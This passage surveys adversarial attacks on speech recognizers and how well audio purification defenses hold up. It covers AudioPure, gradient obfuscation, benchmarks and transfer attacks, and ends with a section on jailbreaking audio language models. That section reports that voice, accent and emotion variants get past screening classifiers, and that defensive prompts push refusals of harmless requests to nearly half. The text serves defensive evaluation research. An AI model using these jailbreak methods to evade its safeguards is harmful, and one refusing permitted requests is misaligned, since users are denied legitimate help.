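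Wu and colleagues also tried a transfer attack. They trained a copy of the classifier on the defended system's outputs and made adversarial examples against that copy. AudioPure with five purification steps kept 94% accuracy on these examples, but the undefended classifier kept 58%, so the attack was weak even without the defense.

The comparison also lacks a baseline that adds noise without removing it, so it is unclear how much of AudioPure's protection comes from the noise. Wu and colleagues did test an ordinary neural denoiser without added noise. Its accuracy fell to 1% after 70 attack steps, compared with 41% after they trained it on adversarial examples.

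### Certified accuracy

Wu and colleagues also combined AudioPure with randomized smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each clip and a single denoising step. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothed system classified 45% of clips correctly and had a guaranteed accuracy of 40% against any perturbation with a Euclidean norm up to 0.25. A classifier trained on noisy digits did about as well (49% and 39%). AudioPure did better at larger norms. At 1.5, for example, its guaranteed accuracy was 13%, compared with 3% for the classifier.

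A radius of 0.25 almost covers the main attack budget, because a change of 0.002 in every sample has a norm of 0.253. The proof therefore guarantees about 40% accuracy near the budget at which the attack left 84% accuracy. But the two figures describe different systems. The guarantee uses noise of 0.5, which is about 20 times the amount in the default AudioPure and ruins most of the clips even without an attack. At the default noise level, a test with 100,000 copies could guarantee a radius of at most about 0.09, even if every copy gave the same answer. That is well below the attack budget, so the 84% depends entirely on the attack.

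### The adjoint method

To attack a purifier with exact gradients, the attacker has to differentiate back through every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values for each step, which takes too much memory for a typical image purifier that runs about 100 steps. AudioPure's adaptive attack used the adjoint method instead, as earlier work on images had done.

The adjoint method treats purification as a continuous random process. It stores the purified output and the gradient of the loss at that point, then solves a second equation that runs the process in the opposite direction. The solver recomputes the intermediate recordings instead of storing them all, and updates the gradient as it goes.

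The result is exact only if the steps are infinitely small. In the step from xₙ to xₙ₋₁, the true gradient depends on the network's response at xₙ. A simple solver that starts from the purified end has only xₙ₋₁, so it uses the network's response there. The two recordings differ by the noise that the step removed and added, and a neural network can respond quite differently at nearby points. The recomputed path can drift further from the real one with each step.

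Wu and colleagues state that this method lets the attacker compute the full gradients accurately, but they report no comparison with ordinary backpropagation. Errors have little chance to build up over only three steps, so AudioPure's gradients may be more accurate than those of a 100-step purifier. But ordinary backpropagation through three steps fits in memory, so the attack did not need the approximation.

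### What happened to image purifiers

AudioPure follows DiffPure, an image defense that Nie and colleagues published in 2022. DiffPure's original test used similar approximate gradients and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Liu and Wei (2025) recount in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?* that Lee and Kim (2023) found this figure much too high, recommended PGD with full gradients and EOT, and estimated the accuracy at 46.84%.

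A second problem is that most evaluations purified each finished adversarial example only once before checking whether the classifier was right. Purification is random, so an example may fool the classifier on some runs and not on others. An example that succeeds 10% of the time will usually fail in a single run, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. *DiffHammer* (2024) therefore counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label, as if the attacker were making repeated login attempts. Under this rule, its attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 22.66%.

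Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors even in software that was supposed to compute exact gradients. One came from rounding, because a common library stored the time of each diffusion step in one number format while the gradient code could use another. Over a 100-step purification, these tiny differences added up to an error as large as the gradient. DiffHammer's code had a different fault, computing the images with one step size and the gradients with another.

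With these faults corrected, a standard attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 17.19% under the ten-attempt rule. Kassis and colleagues also found that better gradients alone reduced accuracy to 48.05% under the old rule of a single purification, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation. They recommend that defenders purify each image several times and take a majority vote, which raised accuracy under attack to 39.45% with ten copies. Another attack, which makes smooth changes over many neighboring pixels and limits them with a perceptual measure, reduced accuracy to about 3% even with the vote.

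| Test of DiffPure or a similar purifier on CIFAR-10 | Main change from earlier tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | – | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Full gradients with EOT | 46.84% |
| *DiffHammer* | Attacker wins if any of ten purifications fails | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Same rule, corrected gradients | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority vote over ten purifications | 39.45% |
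| Liu and Wei | Attacker knows the random draws | 23.7% |

The classifiers and test images differ between rows, so small gaps mean little.

In the last test in the table, Liu and Wei fixed the randomness by using the same random numbers for the attack and the evaluation. Accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD with fresh randomness, 59.3% under PGD with EOT, and 23.7% under PGD with the randomness fixed. When they attacked one set of random draws and tested on another, accuracy was 77.4%. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from the attacker not knowing the noise.

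The 23.7% figure roughly measures how much protection the purifier gives without secrecy. It doesn't estimate how often a real attacker would fail, because a defender may legitimately keep fresh noise secret. Liu and Wei attribute the protection to compression. For a fixed set of random draws, the purifier shrank a small ball of similar images to about a quarter of its original radius, so perturbed images ended up closer together and fewer crossed into another class.

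This protection depended on the amount of diffusion. With the randomness fixed, accuracy was 0.1% at 10 diffusion steps, 8.6% at 50 and 23.7% at 100. These results don't show how AudioPure, which uses three steps, would perform without secret noise, because step counts do not carry over from one model to another. On the usual schedule for image models, ten steps add noise smaller than the attacker's budget, while AudioPure's three steps add noise about 12 times the budget. None of these studies tested AudioPure with fixed noise. Kassis and colleagues expect speech purifiers to have the same weakness as image purifiers, but they tested only images.

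### The speaker-verification retest of 2026

In July 2026, Bai, Chen and colleagues tested AudioPure with and without its denoiser in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*. A speaker-verification system accepts or rejects a claimed identity by comparing a similarity score with a threshold. The researchers measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of attempts. Guessing gives 50%, and a higher rate means the attack has made impostors score higher than genuine speakers.

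The system's error rate was 1.25% on 4,000 ordinary trials. A 50-step attack that could change each sample by at most 30 units raised it to 69.35%. If these are 16-bit units, the limit is about 0.0009, less than half the limit in the digit test. The attack was a version of PGD with momentum, which keeps part of each earlier gradient when choosing the next step.

Bai and colleagues first used perturbations made without regard to the defense. With one purification step, the error rate was 3.85% for the full method and 4.05% when they added the noise but skipped the denoising, a difference of about four trials in 2,000. With three steps, noise alone gave a slightly lower error rate than the full method, 5.95% against 7.00%. When they rescaled the recording as AudioPure does but left out the noise, the error rate stayed at 69.35%. Nearly all of the protection against an attacker who ignores the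 defense therefore came from the noise.

The results changed under an adaptive attack, which used gradients through the complete defended system, again for 50 steps. The comparison included plain noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is almost the same as one-step AudioPure without the denoiser if DiffWave has the noise schedule described above. It also included Bai and colleagues' defense, in which a neural network chooses noise intended to help the verifier.

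| Defense | Error rate, no attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | 69.35% |
| Plain noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, mixed as in diffusion | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| The same, with AudioPure's denoiser | 1.80% | 4.35% | 11.95% |
| The same, with a denoiser trained for the learned noise | 2.35% | 5.45% | 20.60% |
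| Learned noise, simply added | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |

Plain noise and AudioPure were equally good against the fixed attack, but under the adaptive one their error rates were 41.60% and 10.40%.

### Two readings of the gap

The denoiser may add real robustness. The compression that Liu and Wei measured would have this effect, since a denoiser that maps similar recordings to nearly the same output leaves the attacker less influence over the verifier. The adaptive attack also raised AudioPure's error rate from 3.85% to 10.40%, so the attack's gradients were of some use.

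Alternatively, the denoiser may only make the gradients harder to use. The recordings that reached the verifier support this, because they were about equally noisy with AudioPure and with plain noise. Measured against the clean speech, the distortion ratio was 12.49 dB for AudioPure and 12.42 dB for plain noise, and Whisper's word error rate was 8.64% and 8.49%. AudioPure's formulas may explain why. In the last reverse step, σ₁ equals √β₁, or 0.01, so this step adds as much noise as the first step did. If the code follows the formula, one-step AudioPure adds noise, subtracts its estimate of that noise, and then adds the same amount again. This helps the verifier little, but the attacker has to compute gradients through a neural network and two random draws, whereas plain noise involves only one draw.

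The other rows of the table also suggest that denoising itself provides little robustness. Placing AudioPure's denoiser behind the learned noise did not help, and a denoiser trained for that noise nearly doubled the error rate under attack. Bai and colleagues' defense, which only adds the learned noise, was the easiest to attack, even though attacking it also requires gradients through a network. A network in the gradient's path is therefore not enough to explain AudioPure's result.

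The gradient explanation seems somewhat more likely, but the attack was too weak to settle the question. Bai and colleagues mention no EOT, no restarts from different starting points and no repeated submissions of the same recording, and they do not say whether they used the adjoint method or ordinary backpropagation. Momentum partly substitutes for EOT because it combines gradients from steps with different noise, but it cannot replace many draws at each step. Fifty steps were also too few, since even without a defense the error rate rose from 69.35% at 50 steps to 81.20% at 200.

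The adaptive examples made against plain noise raised the error rate to 41.60% with the noise in place, but only to 2.40% without it. The verifier may respond so differently to speech with and without noise that an attack on one does not work on the other. The attack and the final test may also have used the same noise, so that the perturbation fitted those particular random numbers. If that happened for plain noise but not for AudioPure, it would account for part of the gap.

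### An experiment that would decide

A tester could run the same attack on AudioPure and on plain noise, with ordinary backpropagation through all the denoising steps. This is feasible for three steps. Kassis and colleagues describe it as possible for about ten steps of an image purifier. Checkpointing, which recomputes internal values instead of storing them, reduces the memory needed without changing the result. The tester should increase both the number of draws averaged at each attack step and the number of attack steps until the attack stops improving.

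If AudioPure's error rate then rises close to that of plain noise, the original gap came from poor gradients. If it stays near 10% while plain noise fails, the denoiser adds robustness. Three further checks would make the answer more secure:

- Freeze the random numbers and confirm that the attack becomes much stronger. Whatever accuracy remains measures the denoiser's own contribution, as in Liu and Wei's test.
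- Pass the examples that defeated plain noise through AudioPure. This needs no gradient through the denoiser, so a high success rate would be hard to explain away.
- Submit each finished example ten times and report how often at least one attempt succeeds. This matters for speaker verification, where a rejected caller can usually try again.

The attack takes a moderate amount of computation. Bai and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds of computation per second of audio for three-step AudioPure. If computing a gradient takes three times as long as an ordinary run, 100 attack steps with 20 draws each would take about 13 minutes for a one-second clip. A hundred clips would take about a day on one graphics processor.

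None of the studies described here reports an attack that fully breaks AudioPure at its original budget of 0.002. The retest used a smaller budget on a different task, and AudioPure still did far better than no defense. But the 84% on spoken digits is probably too high, because it was measured using a type of gradient that overstated robustness on images, and probably by scoring each example on a single purification.

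### How newer purifiers test themselves

The learned-noise defense of Bai and colleagues was tested with the same 50-step adaptive attack as AudioPure. They call it useful even against an attacker who knows the purifier fully, and the best version had an error rate of 9.35%. That claim is limited in the same way as the AudioPure result, because the test did not include EOT, longer attacks or repeated submissions.

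*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, October 2026) proposes a defense for systems that distinguish synthetic speech from real speech. Full purification can erase the small flaws that reveal synthetic speech, so the defense first purifies each recording lightly and checks how much the detector's score changes. If the change is large, it purifies the recording strongly. Otherwise, it uses the original.

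The adaptive attack used BPDA with the identity function, together with EOT, for 20 steps with 8 draws each on 120 synthetic and 120 genuine recordings. On one detector, the error rate rose from 4.25% under a fixed attack to 25.00% under the adaptive one, compared with 64.17% without a defense. The adaptive examples mostly avoided the strong purification because the system flagged about a third of them, compared with over 90% of the fixed ones. Quantization, one of the oldest and simplest defenses, did better on this detector, with an error rate of 16.67%, but the new system did best on the other detector attacked.

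Including EOT is an improvement on the July test, but the identity function is a poor substitute for a diffusion model. When Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure this way, DiffPure kept 72.27% accuracy under majority voting, compared with 39.45% against exact gradients. Kayhan and Yan chose BPDA because differentiating through the full process takes a lot of computation, and they acknowledge that more steps or draws may produce a stronger attack. Their purifier takes 6 to 9 seconds for the light pass and up to 45 for the strong one. Even their short attack requires 160 runs of the defense per recording, which could take more than two hours if run one at a time.

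## Attempts at a shared benchmark for speech robustness

Wu and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Kayhan and Yan each tested purifiers with their own recordings, models and perturbation budgets, so readers cannot tell from the published figures which defense is strongest. Image researchers had the same problem until they adopted a common test. Speech researchers have built parts of a common test, but mostly to compare recognizers.

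### What RobustBench gave image research

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for image classifiers. More than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared by then, and it was often unclear which defenses worked. The leaderboard fixes the datasets and how much an attacker may change each image. On CIFAR-10, for example, the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The organizers run the tests themselves and distribute more than 80 of the models so that anyone can attack them.

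Every model is tested with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different loss functions, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one is a black-box attack that needs no gradients. They run in sequence, each only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break, so a model gets credit for an image only if all four fail on it. The settings are the same for every model, so a defender cannot weaken the test by choosing a poor step size.

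A fixed perturbation budget and attack suite make progress measurable. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard kept 66.6% accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.3% for the best of 98 models at the same budget. It also makes a comparison that the leaderboard leaves out, and finds the 98 models on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

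AutoAttack is still only a first test. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, for example, did well under it and then failed against an attack built for that defense. Defenders can also adjust a design until a standard suite fails to break it, even if the design is not robust. Croce and colleagues expected this, so AutoAttack warns when its result may be unreliable, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any outside attack has achieved. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside attacks, but volunteers submitted too few.

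The leaderboard also excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimization loop on each input, because such designs often stop standard attacks without adding much robustness. Under the same rules, a speech leaderboard could rank few existing defenses. Quantization and codecs give no useful gradient, while randomized smoothing and AudioPure add fresh noise to every recording. WaveGuard and the temporal-dependency detector are not classifiers. Dompteur and the simple differentiable filters come closest to qualifying. The audio defenses that most need a common test are therefore mostly the kinds that Croce and colleagues judged too hard to test in a standard way.

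### A common set of attacks for recognizers

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, criticized most papers for still testing their attacks on the same one or two old recognizers. They released robust_speech, a package of attacks built on the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain, and ran it on seven recognizers with LibriSpeech recordings.

Two of the recognizers use LSTM networks, a type of recurrent network, and two use Transformers. In each pair, one model has only an encoder and uses the CTC loss, and the other adds a decoder that produces the transcript piece by piece. The remaining three are versions of wav2vec2, which first learns from unlabeled speech and then from a smaller amount of transcribed speech. The attacks include untargeted PGD, a version of the 2018 targeted attack, the genetic attack and the frequency-removing attack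 from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*. The table shows results for five recognizers on 100 recordings.

| Recognizer | Word error rate, no attack | Targeted attack: success | Targeted attack: signal-to-noise ratio | Word error rate under the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| LSTM, encoder only | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer with decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
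| Transformer, encoder only | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec2, large | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

The Transformers look far weaker than the LSTMs under the targeted attack, since every attack on the Transformers succeeded with much quieter noise. PGD gave the opposite ranking. Olivier and Raj found this hard to explain and concluded that researchers should test new models against more than one attack and new attacks on more than one model.

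Models with a decoder resisted both attacks better than encoder-only models, and the researchers suggested that the extra depth may obscure the gradients. The LSTM results may have a similar cause. The targeted attack tightens its limit on the perturbation only after a success, so its failure on a third of the recordings suggests that the optimizer got stuck. If so, part of the LSTMs' apparent robustness comes from a weakness in the attack.

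The genetic attack's success depends heavily on the task. In earlier tests it worked on most one-word commands. On full sentences, with noise 20 dB below the speech, it added only 8 to 20 points to the word error rate, even though Olivier and Raj had given it the easier goal of causing any error. Stopping this attack on sentences is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

The study included no defenses. It gives later researchers undefended baselines and working code, but they still have to adapt the attacks to each defense.

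### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of difficulties. Its 114 scenarios include background noise, echo, accents, dinner-party conversation, synthetic voices and changes of pitch or speed. Eight scenarios are adversarial and use two untargeted white-box attacks, each at four noise levels from 40 to 10 dB below the speech. One attack, PGD, tailors the noise to each recording, and the other finds a single noise pattern that causes transcription errors on many recordings.

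The main measure is the rise in word error rate over clean speech. For ordinary disturbances, Shah and colleagues divide this rise by an estimate of how much the disturbance damages the sound, so errors on mildly altered speech count for more. The adversarial figures below are plain percentage points, averaged over noise levels and the English datasets. Lower is better in every column.

| Recognizer | Ordinary disturbances, adjusted | Noise tailored to each recording | One noise pattern for all recordings |
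|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary 1B | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec2 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Of the five models, Whisper large-v2 was the most robust to ordinary disturbances and wav2vec2 large was the least, but wav2vec2 large was the most robust to tailored noise. Whisper base was the least robust to tailored noise and the most robust to the shared pattern. Robustness to ordinary disturbances is therefore poor evidence of robustness to attack, and robustness to one kind of attack does not predict robustness to another.

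Shah and colleagues conclude that wav2vec2 models are the most robust to adversarial attacks. But in tests by Olivier and Raj, a targeted attack made a large wav2vec2 model output the attacker's exact phrase every time, with noise 32 dB below the speech. Shah and colleagues also found that models trained with the CTC loss resisted attacks best, while Olivier and Raj found them easier to attack than models with a decoder. Both results may be correct, since the models and settings differ, but a buyer could draw opposite conclusions from them about which recognizer is robust.

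Speech Robust Bench adds to the difficulty by averaging over attacks and noise levels, which combines results for noise that people may not notice with results for noise at 10 dB that they plainly hear. RobustBench instead counts the worst result for each image. Croce and colleagues had listed average-case reporting and excessively large perturbations among the known shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier image benchmark.

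Like robust_speech, Speech Robust Bench ranks recognizers and does not test defenses. Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard ranks recognizers on real-world recordings and does not test them against attacks. As of late 2026, there seems to be no maintained leaderboard for speech defenses, although one could exist that research papers do not cite.

### Attacks outside the usual suite

Most of these tests add a small perturbation to the waveform. The Kenansville attack, which got past the temporal-dependency detector, instead removes weak frequency components.

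*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* tested its attack on recordings of the 1,000 most common English words, using five recognizers, including two from Google. Every recognizer eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong while the speech stayed comprehensible. The paper counted speech as comprehensible if its squared error stayed below that of the codec used in older mobile networks. Olivier and Raj later found that the attack had little effect on LibriSpeech sentences unless the removed sound was less than 20 dB below the speech, a change people easily heard. They suspect that the attack works best on recordings that are already hard to recognize. Single words also lack the context that could help a recognizer recover from a damaged vowel. Because the two papers used different recordings and measured distortion differently, their results cannot settle the disagreement, as tests on a common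 set of recordings with one measure could have.

The listening evidence for the attack is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Sixty-one people transcribed a one-minute phone conversation in which some parts had been altered. Their average accuracy was 98% on the unaltered speech and 90% on the altered speech. The experimenters found no significant difference because the p-value was 0.024 and they had set the threshold at 0.01, but the difference would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

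The feature-vocoder attack of June 2026 resynthesizes the recording from altered speech features instead of adding noise to it. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares it with waveform attacks on the small version of Whisper. The experimenters made all the examples on the undefended model and then tested defended versions on them. They reported word error rates on LibriSpeech.

| Defense | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Feature-vocoder attack |
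|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard transformation | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |

A test with PGD alone would make AudioPure and adversarial training look almost perfect. Under the feature-vocoder attack, both get about 71% of the words wrong. Three other versions of adversarial training had similar error rates, between 67% and 71%.

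Much of the change does not depend on the new kind of attack. VMI-FGSM also adds noise to the waveform, but it uses gradients from nearby points so that its examples work on other models. AudioPure's error rate was 8% under PGD and 42% under VMI-FGSM. None of the attacks took the defenses into account, so an adaptive waveform attack might have done as well as the new one. The table shows that a plain PGD test overstated how robust these defenses are, but it cannot show how much of the remaining gap is due to the vocoder.

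The comparison also depends on how the experimenters matched the attacks. Because a limit on the change to each sample means little when a vocoder rebuilds the entire waveform, they allowed any setting that scored at least 2.5 on three neural networks that predict sound quality, then chose the one that did the most damage to the undefended model. Clean speech scored 3.07 to 3.76 on these networks, and the new attack scored 2.95 to 3.59. Ten volunteers could not tell the altered recording from the original in 86% of pairs, and they heard nothing suspicious in 92% of the altered recordings played alone. A defender could fairly object that AudioPure claimed robustness only to changes of 0.002 per sample, but a recording that sounds normal and transcribes wrongly is a problem for a transcription service regardless of that limit.

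The English results are more trustworthy than the Chinese ones in the same study. In the Chinese test with AudioPure, the character error rate was 27.7% on clean speech but 6.0% under an attack that mutes Whisper. An attack is unlikely to reduce errors this much, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

### Transfer between recognizers

Transfer tests are a useful check on gradient obfuscation, but the examples can fail because the recognizer they were made on differs from the target. The defense then appears to stop an attack that would have failed without it. Evaluators can detect this by running the same examples on the target with its defense switched off.

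This matters more for speech than for images because targeted speech attacks used to transfer very poorly. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) cites an earlier finding that examples made on one DeepSpeech 2 model failed even on a copy trained in the same way. In the robust_speech tests, targeted examples made on one conventional recognizer had error rates of 86% to 108% against the target phrase when played to another. Untargeted PGD at 25 dB raised the error rate to only 14% to 34%, except when the two models shared an encoder, where it reached 121%.

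In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rejected a competing survey's conclusion that transfer attacks "almost universally fail". They transferred gradient-based examples from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's commercial service and released the recordings. They argued that transfer usually fails because the examples contain only weak traces of the target phrase, which is a shortcoming of the attack and not a property of speech recognition.

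Some transfer figures are also estimates. The Kenansville paper gives a table of transfer probabilities between recognizers, from 3% to 87%. The experimenters calculated each one as the share of examples made for one recognizer whose distortion was at least as large as the average needed to fool the other, without testing those examples on the other recognizer. This assumes that two recognizers fail on the same recordings at the same level of distortion, which may not be true.

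Newer recognizers have made transfer much easier. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj made targeted examples from 85 recordings, using wav2vec2 and HuBERT together and a third model to decide when to stop. All three models were first trained on unlabeled speech (self-supervised pretraining). The researchers tested the examples on 12 other recognizers, with the noise about 30 dB below the speech. They defined targeted success as 100% minus the word error rate against the target phrase.

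| Recognizers tested | Number | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining on the same or similar speech | 6 | 50–81% |
| Self-supervised pretraining on other speech collections | 2 | 20–22% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% |

All eight recognizers with self-supervised pretraining also got every word of the speaker's sentence wrong on average.

To test whether pretraining caused adversarial examples to transfer, Olivier and colleagues trained wav2vec2 models without it. These models were less accurate, which could itself have affected transfer, so the researchers also tested pretrained models fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of transcribed speech, which were about as inaccurate. Examples still transferred much better to the pretrained models. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the substitute model during optimization, the attack fitted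 the substitute faster but transferred less well. A weak transfer result may therefore only mean that the tester left out measures such as dropout.

Many organizations now fine-tune a public recognizer on their own recordings, so attackers can use the public model as an even closer substitute for the target. *TransferBreaker*, published in October 2026, tests this case on four large recognizers in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The fine-tuned models had an average word error rate of 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% on adversarial examples made using only the public base model. Even 1,000 hours of fine-tuning did not remove the weakness. A test with examples from an unrelated recognizer would be almost useless for judging the security of such a system.

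The defense in *TransferBreaker* fine-tunes the model on adversarial examples made against the base model, and it reduced the 92.6% to 27.8%. This figure assumes that the attacker has only the base model. *TransferBreaker* also considers an attacker who knows the defense, applies it to the base model with other data, and attacks the resulting model. An early version of the defense gave limited protection against this attacker, so a later version added training examples that combine gradients from the base model and the fine-tuned one. The paper reports that this substantially improved protection against the informed attacker but somewhat weakened it against the simpler one. This is a better test than the usual one, but the informed attacker still relies on transfer and has no access to the deployed model's gradients.

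### Testing jailbreak defenses for audio language models

Audio language models take speech as input and answer in their own words. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. These answers have no correct transcript to compare with, so another model usually has to judge whether they are harmful. A defense can look good by making the model refuse more often, so testers also play harmless requests and count the refusals.

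Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a text benchmark, into speech. They ran five kinds of attack on ten open models and used a language model as the judge. The two defenses were VoiceShield, a classifier that screens the audio first, and a system prompt instructing the model to be careful.

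| Defense | Average attack success | Strongest attack | Directly spoken jailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 45.8% | 17.6% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 16.5% | 44.1% | 0.4% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 6.4% | 9.8% | 7.3% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the openly spoken jailbreaks, which lowered the average, but it hardly affected the strongest attack. That attack tries 20 versions of a request with different voices, accents or emotions and counts as successful if any one works. It takes about 75 seconds per request, compared with 3 seconds for the plain request, but the delay may not matter to an attacker who automates it.

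Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, used different materials throughout. They took harmful requests from three audio collections, AJailBench, JALMBench and SACRED-Bench, which include altered sound, several languages and conversations between speakers. Llama-Guard-3, a language model, labeled the answers as safe or unsafe. For harmless requests, they converted the text benchmark XSTest to speech and counted an answer as a refusal if it matched a phrase on a fixed list.

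Their defense reads a model's internal state for signs of risk and strengthens refusal when it finds them. Across six models, it cut the share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% when trained on other samples from the same three collections used for testing. When they left the tested collection out of training, the share was 2.6%, which is a better guide to how the defense would perform against new attacks.

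The ranking of defenses depended on the benchmark. On Qwen2-Audio, transcribing the speech first and passing on only the text reduced unsafe answers on SACRED-Bench from 42.5% to 3.2%, but raised them on JALMBench from 16.7% to 31.1%. A defensive system prompt, the stronger defense in the tests by Feng and colleagues, also raised the JALMBench rate, to 27.0%. The model, prompt wording and judge could each explain part of the difference between the two studies.

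Neither study includes a fully adaptive test. The attack with 20 versions runs against the defended system and succeeds if any version gets through, but it does not use the failures to improve later versions. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks aimed at their defense. Its risk detector is a small neural network with ordinary gradients, so a white-box tester could include the detector's score in the attack, as earlier tests did with speech detectors. Feng and colleagues also say they left out adaptive white-box attacks.

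Tests of defenses that alter the sound have the same gap. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, the neural codec EnCodec stopped an optimized attack almost every time, but the attack had not been optimized with the codec in place. In the tests by Prescott and colleagues, attacks with better gradients had made some neural codecs less effective as defenses.

The two studies also measure the effect on ordinary users differently. The defensive prompt tested by Feng and colleagues raised refusals of harmless requests by 29 percentage points, to nearly half. The defense by Liao and colleagues added an average of 6.3 points to a starting rate of about 17%, but the two increases aren't directly comparable, because XSTest contains different requests and matching set phrases can miss refusals in unusual words. Results for the second defense also varied widely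 between models. Voxtral Small refused 3.2% of the harmless requests without it and 10.9% with it. Refusal rates don't measure whether the remaining answers were useful, a limit Feng and colleagues acknowledge in their own measure.
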